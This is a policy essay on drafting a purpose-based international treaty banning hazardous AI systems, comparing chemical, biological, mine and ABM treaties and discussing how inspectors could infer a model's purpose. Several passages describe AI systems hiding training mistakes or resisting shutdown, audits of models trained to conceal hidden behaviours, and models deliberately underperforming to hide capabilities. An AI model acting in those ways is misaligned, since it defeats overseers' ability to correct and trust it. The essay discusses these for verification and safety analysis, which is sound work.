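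To protect ordinary research, they limit the definition to models whose dangerous capability is available at once or after "low-resource modifications". They exclude a crop-monitoring model, for example, because they say it would need substantial retraining to identify military targets. But engineers can often teach an image-recognition model new objects with a few thousand labelled pictures and a rented chip. As fine-tuning gets cheaper, the "low-resource modifications" condition will cover more civilian models.

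The larger difficulty is that "or" joins the two conditions, so meeting either is enough. The toxicologist's model does not meet the first, but it may meet the second, because a model good enough to predict which molecules are poisonous may be good enough to design one. This matters less for the use Gupta and Reddie intend, deciding when export controls and disclosure rules should apply. A false alarm there might mean a delay and some paperwork for a company, whereas under a treaty ban backed by criminal law it could send the toxicologist to prison.

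Under the chemical weapons treaty, a chemical that can poison people falls within the definition of a chemical weapon, but a permitted purpose can exempt it. An AI clause could likewise use capability to identify the systems whose owners must justify them.

### Pledges and thresholds

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), responded to calls for a treaty after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. He argues that a successful agreement between governments could take one of two forms.

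The first is a political commitment not to use AI in research to develop advanced biological weapons. This is the simplest form of purpose-based ban, and the leaders of China, Russia and the United States would need to back it personally. Lewis thinks that is unlikely for now, because China and Russia are preoccupied and the American administration prefers to focus on trade.

The second form is performance thresholds, like those in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among countries that export missile technology. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Engineers can calculate both figures from a missile's design. According to Lewis, nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose equivalent figures that would last. Governments also choose thresholds to suit themselves, and he recalls that China used to propose limits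 on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

Lewis therefore considers an AI agreement premature and would amend existing treaties instead. The Harvard Sussex Program's *AI Anxieties in the Chemical and Biological Weapons Prohibition Regimes* (2023) also favoured adapting existing frameworks over building new ones.

Amending the existing treaties is sensible for chemical and biological weapons, though the amendments would have to concern inspection, since the bans already cover AI. Lewis's first version of the pledge would add no new legal duty, because members of the biological treaty have already promised not to develop such weapons by any method. But no comparable arms control treaty exists to amend for an AI system that disables power grids, or for one that nobody can switch off.

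### Why drafters might still prefer purpose wording

The best argument for a purpose clause is how well the old ones have lasted. The biological treaty dates from 1972, before gene editing or computer-designed viruses. Bijl and colleagues argue that it covers AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and "mirror" organisms (speculative microbes built from mirror-image molecules) whenever someone uses them for hostile ends. The BWPP, a network that monitors the treaty, reported that many delegations at the 2022 review conference thought the wording agreed at the previous conference already covered all scientific developments, while others wanted to mention particular ones. The American compute rule of January 2025, by contrast, had been dropped by the end of that summer.

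The wording lasted partly because so much of it went unenforced. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years while party to the treaty, and the text never had to be amended. Still, when governments find evidence of a violation, they can enforce a clause that has kept its meaning more readily than one that names outdated AI models.

A ban worded by purpose also permits most civilian work. A university in Kenya that trained a very large model to recognise crop diseases could break a compute limit, but it would not violate a ban on hostile uses. Gupta and Reddie complain that compute thresholds ration AI by wealth and keep poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Those countries would have less reason to resent a rule that let them build any AI they wanted for peaceful purposes.

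### A specimen clause

The following illustrative clause adapts Article II(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, replacing types and quantities with scale, training data and modifications. No government has proposed it.

> 1. No Party shall develop, acquire, keep or use a hazardous AI system, except where the holder intends it for permitted purposes, and only as long as its scale, training data and any modifications are consistent with those purposes.
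>
> 2. A hazardous AI system is one that can cause, or greatly help someone to cause, many deaths or the lasting loss of services that a population depends on, regardless of its size or how its developer trained it.
>
> 3. Permitted purposes are (a) industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful purposes; (b) purposes directly related to protection against hazardous AI systems; and (c) military purposes that do not depend on causing the harms in paragraph 2.

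Paragraph 2 has the same function as toxicity in the chemical treaty. It is limited to severe harm, so the treaty would not cover a pupil's cruel poem or a tenant's forged reference. Paragraph 3 leaves out law enforcement, which caused a lot of trouble in the chemical treaty, although police forces would probably object.

Scale means the computing power a developer uses to train and run a system. It replaces quantity because an inspector learns very little from counting copies of a file, but running a million copies at once takes a great many chips. Training data and modifications replace type. If a company said its model was for translating menus, inspectors would ask why it had trained the model on a library of computer viruses. They would also ask why a shop had fine-tuned its customer-service model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks.

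The clause contains no numbers. Like the biological treaty, it would leave inspectors and governments to argue in each case about what fits the stated purpose.

### A vaccine firm's protein-design model

The clause works best for a specialised model with an obvious use. In June 2026 the BBC reported on a "world-first" vaccine designed by AI, according to a news digest from IDSA (2026), an Indian defence institute. Suppose a vaccine firm uses a model that proposes proteins likely to fold into a chosen shape. The firm designs a harmless protein that resembles part of a virus, so that a patient's immune system learns to recognise the virus. But the model could also help someone alter a dangerous virus so that the immune system fails to recognise it, which is enough to make the model hazardous under paragraph 2.

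The firm's purpose is medical, so it has an exception. Its model is trained on protein structures, which fit that purpose, and runs on a few dozen chips. Inspectors might find that the firm has fine-tuned the model on measurements of which mutations let a virus escape antibodies. A vaccine designer would want these data to prepare for new variants, but they could also raise suspicion, so the inspectors would have to look at what the firm did next. If it had vaccine candidates in animal trials, the data would be easy to explain.

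Modifications can be very small. In an experiment that the OPCW report describes, researchers changed a commercial drug-discovery model to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. The model then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical weapons. An inspector who saw that change in a drug company's software would have good reason to question it, but an engineer could make the change and undo it within hours. The clause would have permitted the researchers' experiment, because they did it to warn people of the danger.

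Sundaram notes that people debate how useful such predictions are to a poisoner, since plenty of toxins are already well known and the tool didn't assess whether its molecules were stable. Somebody still has to make and test the substance, and the existing treaties apply once they try to do so for a hostile purpose. For a firm like this one, the new clause would mainly let inspectors ask questions earlier.

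### One general model for hospitals and an army

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose model, capable enough to count as hazardous, to 200 hospitals and to an army. The hospitals use it to summarise patients' records. The army uses it to plan fuel deliveries and, later, to help plan an attack that would cut off a city's water.

The clause applies to each holder separately, as the chemical treaty does with chlorine. The hospitals' copies are lawful. The army's copy is also lawful while the army uses it to plan fuel deliveries, because paragraph 3(c) allows military work that doesn't depend on the harms in paragraph 2. Once the army keeps the model to cut off the water, its copy is prohibited, even though its weights are identical to those in the hospitals' copies.

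The result is reasonable, but the consistency test contributes almost nothing to it. A general model needs a vast amount of computing and text to be good at anything, so the hospitals' needs alone would justify its scale and training data. The army may not have modified the model, since written instructions often suffice. An inspector would have only the army's word and whatever orders or records it was willing to show.

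Gupta and Reddie say their definition could exclude a large model used for benign purposes if there was no credible way to misuse it. That condition would be hard to meet if an army were a customer. They count logistics and intelligence analysis among the uses that can create an asymmetric advantage, so even the fuel deliveries might count as such a use. The second part of their definition would also cover the hospitals' copies, because it depends on what the system can do.

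The drafters would also have to decide what the company must do before selling a model. The BWC Review Conference called for export controls that authorise transfers of biological materials only when the intended use is permitted. A similar rule for AI would require the company to ask the army what it wanted the model for and refuse the sale if that purpose was prohibited. But the army could truthfully answer "logistics" at the time of the sale and later use the model for a prohibited purpose. Anthropic said it could not see what its military customers typed, and a company in that position would not learn that the purpose had changed.

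### A laboratory seeking superintelligence to cure disease

The third case is a laboratory that wants to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Its founders sincerely want to cure cancer.

The specimen clause would let the laboratory go ahead, because medicine and research are permitted purposes. Training its system on every scientific paper it can find is consistent with wanting to cure cancer. So is its planned data centre with a million chips, because a harder problem justifies a bigger computer. A laboratory that hopes to cure every disease can explain any amount of computing, whereas an ink company that needs only two tonnes of a chemical can't explain sixty.

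The danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't correct it or shut it down. A system can score well in training without having learned what its developers wanted. If the system is weak, they notice the mistake and retrain it. A system much more capable than its developers might hide the mistake, or stop them from switching it off so that it can finish its task. People disagree about how likely this is, but it could happen without anyone having a hostile purpose.

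The chemical treaty has the same gap. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The leak would not have breached the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban, even if the convention had been in force, because the owners meant to make pesticide. Governments can leave such disasters to safety law because a leak ends and they can tighten the rules before the next one. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, they might not get a chance to correct the rules afterwards.

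The OPCW report recognises a milder version of the problem, warning that people can misuse AI through ignorance, lack of expertise or excessive trust in a program's output, as well as through malice. Its remedies, such as training and guidance for member states, may prevent some accidents, but a ban that depends on a hostile purpose would not cover accidents.

To cover the laboratory, the drafters would have to add a paragraph that disregards good motives. For example:

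> 4. No Party shall develop, or seek to develop, an AI system that people could not reliably correct or shut down, whatever the purpose.

The words "seek to develop" ban an aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses similar wording for superintelligence itself. Such a ban still depends on what people intend, but this intention is easier to prove than a hostile one, because a laboratory proud of its goal will mention it to investors and in job advertisements. Once the treaty took effect, however, the laboratory could call the same project a research assistant. The ban would also not cover a company that wanted only a better research assistant but kept enlarging it until nobody could control it.

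The word "develop" bans a result, so it would cover that company too, but a breach might be hard to prove in time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can forbid nearly all its members to build nuclear explosives, whatever the purpose, because physicists know what makes one work and inspectors can measure a country's enriched uranium long before it has a bomb. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control, so the first clear proof of a breach might be the disaster the paragraph was meant to prevent.

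The laboratory's founders could fairly object that paragraph 4 might cause deaths by delaying a cure. They could keep using narrower systems, such as the vaccine firm's model, but those might never cure cancer. They might also argue that the paragraph doesn't apply to them because they will be able to shut their system down. If another government had to prove them wrong, it would probably fail, since the system would not exist yet. If the burden of proof were on the founders, they could show that the system shut down every time they told it to in tests, but not that a more capable version would do so outside the laboratory. They might have to wait until somebody found a better test.

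## What a model's design can show about its purpose

A treaty clause based on comparing an AI system's training data and modifications with its stated purpose rests on the assumption that inspectors can infer purpose from how a developer built the system. Earlier treaties relied on the same assumption for shells, mines and radars. The assumption holds fairly well for an AI model built to do one job, but poorly for the general models that hospitals, companies and armies all use.

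### How earlier treaties used design

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans munitions "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals. Because the ban covers chemicals and munitions "together or separately", a shell built to scatter nerve agent is a chemical weapon even when empty. Ordinary shells are not "specifically" designed for this, so the ban leaves them out, although an army that filled them with sarin would still break the treaty by having the sarin. The text published by the OPCW covers other equipment only if it is "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" chemical munitions. That includes a launcher made only for gas rockets but not the lorry that tows it. The treaty's definition of a weapons factory also counts past use, so it includes a large pesticide plant that once made sarin, regardless of what the plant was designed to make.

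The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier sets it off by remote control but not if a tripwire does. A 1996 agreement had used the phrase "primarily designed", and campaigners feared that governments would keep mines by giving them a second function. The 1997 drafters dropped "primarily". Members still disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. Some members judge these mines by what the maker meant them to destroy, others by what makes them explode. The same dispute can arise under any treaty that uses the word "designed".

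The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both countries wanted to keep their air defences, which also consist of radars, launchers and interceptor missiles. According to NTI, an American arms control group, the treaty forbade them to give air-defence equipment the ability to counter long-range missiles, or to test it "in ABM mode". Neither side could easily judge from outside what the other's equipment was able to do, but each could watch the other's missile tests.

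The testing rule needed an exception because engineers also use radars to measure how a weapon performs in a trial. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) recorded the American understanding that the rule did not apply to radars built and used only as test instruments, and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978) recorded the same understanding for the Soviet Union. Each country could place the most powerful of these radars only at agreed test ranges, so it could not spread them across its territory by calling them test instruments.

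The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward (Congressional Research Service, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, 2000). In 1983 American satellites photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. But its shape and direction suited missile warning, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it broke the treaty. The design was good evidence of the radar's purpose because a radar the size of an office block can't easily be turned round or put to other uses.

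The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty never drew a precise line between the defences it limited and defences against shorter-range missiles. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles, but Russia feared that these would also work against its nuclear missiles. In 1997 the two governments agreed that a defence with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second was lawful if its test targets stayed below 5 kilometres a second and 3,500 kilometres in range. The same test limits applied to faster interceptors, but each country still had to decide for itself whether those complied with the treaty. The agreement never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

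### Training data

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found the Zhousidun dataset on Roboflow, a website where people share images for training AI. The dataset, named after the Chinese nickname for the American Aegis air-defence system, contains 608 pictures of warships, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers of American destroyers and similar allied ships. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 76 papers on detecting ships with AI and found that nearly all modern methods look for the whole ship. Fisheries inspectors don't need a model that finds a destroyer's radar, so the boxes suggest a military purpose.

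They show much less about who made the collection and why. The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, and the pictures came from public sources such as news sites and Google Earth. Gupta and colleagues thought the maker could equally be a university researcher, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress a defence company. In 2026 Gupta and Reddie, who had both worked on the 2024 paper, wrote without that caution that the data was for a model to "identify and target" the ships' equipment. That may well be right, but it goes beyond that paper's evidence.

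The Berkeley group also trained a widely used object-detection model on the pictures. On test pictures from the same collection, it scored 0.926 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding every target and penalises false alarms. On computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea, it scored only 0.45. It found about a quarter of the radars and launchers, although 87 per cent of its detections were correct. Gupta and colleagues doubted that any military would use a model this weak, but thought that adding a small set of real-world images could make it powerful. They published the model's weights, and an inspector who found them on a laptop would see a model for locating the vulnerable parts of a destroyer, although its makers built it only to find out what somebody else's data could do.

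The data a developer leaves out of training can also be evidence of a model's purpose. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. The developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every branch of life, but excluded the viruses that infect people, animals and plants. As intended, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of such viruses, and its scores for proteins from human viruses were unrelated to how well those proteins worked.

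An inspector could reasonably infer from the viruses left out of Evo 2's training data that its developers did not want to help anyone make a dangerous virus. Including viruses would be weaker evidence of a harmful purpose, because a vaccine firm has a good reason to train on them. The omission also doesn't show what later users intend, and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* found that further training partly restored the missing ability. Inspectors may never see the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on Evo 2, warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model can do when its developer or government keeps the data secret.

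### The training objective

Training adjusts a model to improve a score, called the training objective. In a specialised system, the few lines of code that define this score can make the developer's aim almost explicit. In the 2022 drug-discovery experiment that the OPCW's experts described, the reward for toxicity would have shown an inspector what the researchers were looking for. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that the experiment's software generated 40,000 possible weapons in only six hours.

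Even so, the objective would not have shown why they were looking for toxic molecules. A pesticide company might also reward toxicity, because it wants ones that kill insects.

The training objective of a general language model shows almost nothing about its purpose. An army and a hospital could use the same code to train a model to predict the next word, and then to give answers that people or other programs rate highly.

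### Traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a better place to look for evidence of purpose, because somebody has deliberately changed an existing model in a particular way. Inspectors who have both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare them, even if the developer has deleted the training data.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, and others had learned to give reckless financial advice. The researchers gave ordinary web text to each fine-tuned model and its original, recorded the activity inside both over the first few words, and subtracted one from the other. They then translated the average difference into words. For one of the baking models, the words included "culinary", although the web text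 was unrelated to food.

An AI investigator that had these results and could put five prompts to the models identified the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39 per cent, even with fifty prompts. But the trace faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. Once half the data was ordinary text, the investigator did no better on average than naming the general topic. Mixing in ordinary text would be an easy way to hide an aim, though the models, especially one of them, also learned the false facts less well. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

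A newer method works better when ordinary text dilutes the fine-tuning data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities the two models gave each possible next word, and listed the words that fine-tuning had most often made more likely. This method beat the 2025 one at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special text.

They also tried it on a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs and then trained to conceal them. The beliefs were about what earns high scores from AI systems that grade other models' answers, such as that a recipe scores higher if it contains chocolate. The list included "chocolate" and gave clues to at least a third of the beliefs. Some clues appeared only when the researchers changed the text, so an inspector would have to guess which texts to try. For example, names of colours appeared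 when the models were given Spanish or multilingual text, because one belief was about colours in Spanish answers.

Other experiments recovered specific details from the training data as well as its topic. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) prompted fine-tuned models with openings as vague as "The" or "In", while exaggerating each model's differences from its original. In 16 of 20 cases, they recovered at least two specific invented details, such as the name of a drug or a vote count. The models also kept mentioning a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one and a chief technology officer in another. The AI system that wrote the training documents had invented her and used her repeatedly. A detail like this could help inspectors trace where a developer got its data and detect whether the developer had lied about it.

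In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of each kind of data a developer had used to fine-tune a model. They blended the weights of the original and fine-tuned models to create a series of models in between, then checked which kinds of sample text would have pushed the weights in the direction they moved. Their best estimates of each category's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 10.4 points for GPT-2, from 2019. Guessing equal shares would have given an error of 15.4 points.

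Inspectors might use such a method to check a company's claim that it had trained a model on four parts hospital letters to one part textbooks. But Huang and colleagues already had samples of every category. Their method could not reveal a library of computer viruses if nobody had included viruses among the samples. They also tested it only on models that are tiny by today's standards.

All these methods require the original model, which a government that trained its own could claim to have deleted. They also show only what somebody taught a model, not why. A list that included "radar", "hull" and "destroyer" would fit either a targeting system or a visitor guide for a naval museum.

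### Audits for hidden behaviour

Auditors can also question a model directly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test how well this works. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained it not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to give Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everybody else normally.

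An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods. The average success rate on those models was 22.2 per cent across all the tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current one might do better, but a real inspector would not get ten guesses before accusing a government.

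Having a model write the user's side of a conversation worked well on the models that flattered Anthropic's staff. They generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of testing how the models treated people from different companies. A model fine-tuned for artillery officers might reveal its purpose in the same way.

Tools that looked inside the models helped less than the best questioning tools. One, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they did not have. This misled the investigator and cut its success rate to 22.3 per cent. In a treaty inspection, such an error could lead to a false accusation.

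Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found the hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues describe another in which auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately doing badly on tests, and at which tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. A government could use a model that deliberately does badly on tests to conceal a capability from inspectors.

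### Test suites

Developers measure progress with test questions and tasks, and what they choose to measure shows what they care about. A company that sells software for reading X-rays will test it on X-rays. If the company's files also contained a test of how often the model could pick out a ship's radar, inspectors would want to know why.

The innocent reason for testing a model's dangerous abilities is often safety, because the developer wants to limit them. The Chinese company Moonshot, for instance, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. It could only find out whether this had worked by testing how well the model could hack. A developer trying to make a model better at hacking could run the same test, so inspectors would learn more from records of what the engineers did with the results, such as whether they kept the highest-scoring version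 or the lowest-scoring one.

A rule against certain tests, like the one in the 1972 missile treaty, could apply to general models as well as specialised ones, because it depends on what people do with a model and not on how they built it. But it would be harder to verify. Each superpower could watch the other's missile tests with satellites and radars, whereas an engineer can test a model against a replica of a power grid's control system inside a data centre, out of view of satellites, and then delete the results.

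### Safeguards

Moonshot's precaution made less difference than the one in Evo 2. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing the cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. This is probably because a model that is very good at writing and repairing software can work out on its own how to break it. Evo 2 had no comparable way to learn about the missing viruses.

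The removal is still evidence about Moonshot's intentions, since a company that wanted to sell a hacking tool would hardly have removed the most useful lessons. But an inspector who took it as proof that the model was harmless would be badly wrong.

Other safeguards apply after a model is finished, for example by blocking dangerous requests or restricting who may use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access. For example, a security company testing a hospital's network needs a model that won't refuse to look for flaws.

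A missing safeguard is therefore weak evidence of hostile purpose. Inspectors would learn more from the customer's application and from Anthropic's reasons for approving it. Deliberately removing safeguards from a model is more suspicious, and could matter under laws on tools "made or adapted" for crime. But safety researchers also remove safeguards, to find out how easily it can be done.

### Connections to sensors and weapons

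A model can't guide a missile until somebody connects it to one. An inspector might find software that takes pictures from a missile's camera, uses the model to locate a ship's radar in them, and sends the result to the steering fins. A fisheries agency would have no use for that software. It is also much harder to explain away than a folder of photographs, because engineers have to write it for a particular weapon and test it with the hardware.

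Connections to sensors are more ambiguous. A coastguard's drone and a navy's drone can both send video to a model that finds ships. The Ploughshares Monitor notes that forces in current conflicts use facial recognition to identify both possible enemies and the dead. The same camera and model could be used to find a soldier or to identify a body so that the family can be informed. Even a connection to a weapon may be lawful, such as when a ship's crew uses the model to shoot down incoming missiles.

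An army can also disconnect a model before an inspection and reconnect it afterwards. This is easy if the model runs on an ordinary computer and exchanges text with other software, but harder if it is on a chip sealed inside a missile, where inspectors would find the model and the missile together.

### Specialised and general models

The most useful evidence of a specialised model's purpose is the labels on its training data, its objective and the equipment connected to it, because the builder had to choose all of these to suit the task. Each may have an innocent explanation, but the explanations have to be consistent with one another. A student might label the radars in photographs of destroyers, for example, but is unlikely to install the resulting model in a missile. A ban on models "specifically designed" for attack could work reasonably well in such cases. It would also remain relevant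 for some time, because a small drone can't carry a data centre and may lose its radio link, so it needs a model small enough to run on board. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's forces run their small models on Jetson Orins, compact computers that also suit civilian robots.

A general model lacks these clues because its developer trains it on text about nearly everything, with an objective that suits any user, and tests it on hundreds of subjects. If an army and a hospital use the same model without fine-tuning it, inspectors can't determine either one's purpose by examining the model. The evidence is in the instructions each gives it, the orders behind those instructions and what each does with the answers.

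## Why the ban weakens when intent cannot be observed

A government that is breaking a purpose-based ban won't show inspectors the orders that prove it. Inspectors have to judge from what they can see, such as buildings, equipment, staff and computer files. If permitted and banned work look alike, they learn very little by examining more of these.

### How little an ambiguous sign proves

In an invented example, a treaty covers 100 laboratories, 5 of which secretly work on weapons. Inspectors look for a warning sign, such as a locked wing that nobody can explain. They find it at 60 per cent of the illicit laboratories, but also at 20 per cent of the honest ones, because honest laboratories can have trade secrets or careless managers. The inspectors therefore flag 3 illicit laboratories and 19 honest ones, so only about 14 per cent of those flagged are illicit.

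The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign at an illicit site ÷ chance of it at an honest site)

The odds that a laboratory is illicit start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The sign is three times as likely at an illicit laboratory as at a legitimate one (60 ÷ 20), so finding it raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 3 in 22. If a sign is equally common at both kinds of laboratory, the ratio is 1 and finding it does not change the odds.

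A bare declaration of peaceful purpose has a likelihood ratio of 1. Every laboratory, honest or cheating, will say it makes vaccines, because saying so takes no effort. A declaration helps only if it commits the laboratory to something inspectors can check, such as how much growth medium it will buy.

A government that wants to be 90 per cent sure a laboratory is cheating before accusing it needs odds of 9 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 19 (a 5 per cent chance), it needs evidence 171 times as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest laboratory (9 × 19). Even a check that caught every cheat could wrongly flag at most one honest laboratory in 171.

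Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence. If five independent signs are each three times as likely at an illicit laboratory as at a legitimate one, all five together are 243 times as likely. But only about 8 per cent of illicit laboratories would show all five. The signs are also unlikely to be independent, because a government that invents a cover story will make the equipment, accounts and staff list fit it.

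The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If half the laboratories were illicit, a ratio of 9 would be enough. Governments that differ in how much they trust the owner can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same locked wing.

Even a correct finding goes out of date. Suppose inspectors could identify honest laboratories perfectly, and each year 2 per cent of those they had cleared switched to weapons work. After five years, almost 10 per cent would have switched.

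### Who suffers from the mistakes

The burden of proof determines whether cheats or honest laboratories benefit from the uncertainty. In the example, a flagged laboratory is still 86 per cent likely to be honest. Of the 78 laboratories that inspectors don't flag, 76, or about 97 per cent, are honest. The table shows the results if a tribunal has only this evidence and closes every laboratory that loses its case.

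| Who has to prove what | Laboratories closed | Cheats left open | Honest laboratories closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser, that weapons work is more likely than not | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The owner, with 90% confidence, that the work is peaceful | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| The owner, with 99% confidence, that the work is peaceful | 100 | 0 | 95 |

Putting the burden of proof on the accuser protects honest laboratories from accusations as weak as Russia's in 2022, but it also protects every cheat. Moving the burden to the owners would close three cheating laboratories and nineteen honest ones. That is worthwhile only if leaving a cheating laboratory open does more than 6.3 times (19 ÷ 3) as much harm as closing an honest one. Many people would accept those closures to prevent a pandemic, but the governments that owned the nineteen honest laboratories might not, and could leave the treaty.

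Inspectors would do better to use the warning sign to decide where to look again. A mistake then disrupts an honest laboratory for a few days. But the second visit has to produce a different kind of evidence, because seeing the same locked door again adds no information.

### Technologies that look alike and are used everywhere

Governments have managed to limit warships and missiles, even though almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others.

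Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's civilian use from its military one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether engineers develop the civilian and military versions in the same way, where and how people deploy it, and how quickly they can convert one version into the other. A battleship, for example, is recognisably military because of its guns and armour. If the two versions look alike, other governments need closer inspections to detect cheating.

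Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection would reveal, and the less willing governments are to admit inspectors. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks, but one who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may learn the weaknesses of the country's other drones, along with valuable trade secrets.

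Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Some changed so much over time that they count as more than one case, which makes 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreement is possible if inspections are limited or unnecessary. |
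| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement is possible with close inspection or a narrow ban. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Agreement almost always fails. |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted inspections to tell missiles from space rockets, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American intelligence could now distinguish them from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

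By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count in favour of their theory because nobody can verify it properly. That is fair, but the convention also suggests that governments can agree on a purpose-based ban in the dead zone if they give up on inspections.

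Chemical weapons are outside the dead zone because armies kept them in specialised units, so inspectors could look for them without learning much about the rest of the armed forces. Chemical companies, however, pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. An army that used AI for everything from payroll to targeting would have more to hide than those armies or companies did, so the chemical treaty's inspections are a poor guide to what governments would accept for AI.

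The list of 24 technologies omits AI because it leaves out anything that only supports or improves a weapon. In a quick rating of some excluded technologies, Vaynman and Volpe judged semiconductors and high-performance computers to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They expect AI to be in the dead zone too. Inspectors would need access to an AI system's inner workings to learn its use, and governments would fear that even a little access might expose other military systems or commercial products.

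Some writers suggest that states should instead regulate behaviour whose effects others can observe. For example, a treaty could forbid attacks on power grids without trying to control who develops the software. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

Five cases with one exception are weak evidence that an AI agreement is impossible, and the ratings depend on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe also say that technology is only one influence on whether states cooperate. Specialised AI models are also easier to distinguish than general ones. But Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains why more inspectors might not make a purpose-based ban work.

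### When better inspection makes agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out the problem as a bargain between a state that might arm secretly and a rival that watches it. Let λ be the chance that the secret effort produces a weapon in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. They assume that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to gain bargaining power. The chance that cheating comes to light in that period is therefore:

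λ + τ(1 − λ)

If λ is 10 per cent and the rival's spies and satellites give a τ of 30 per cent, the chance of being caught is 37 per cent. If inspectors raise τ to 80 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Roughly speaking, the state will keep the agreement if this chance, multiplied by what it would lose when caught, exceeds what it expects to gain by cheating. Monitoring therefore has to be good enough to deter cheating, but not perfect. If civilian and military work look alike, τ is lower and the state has to admit more inspectors to reach the same level.

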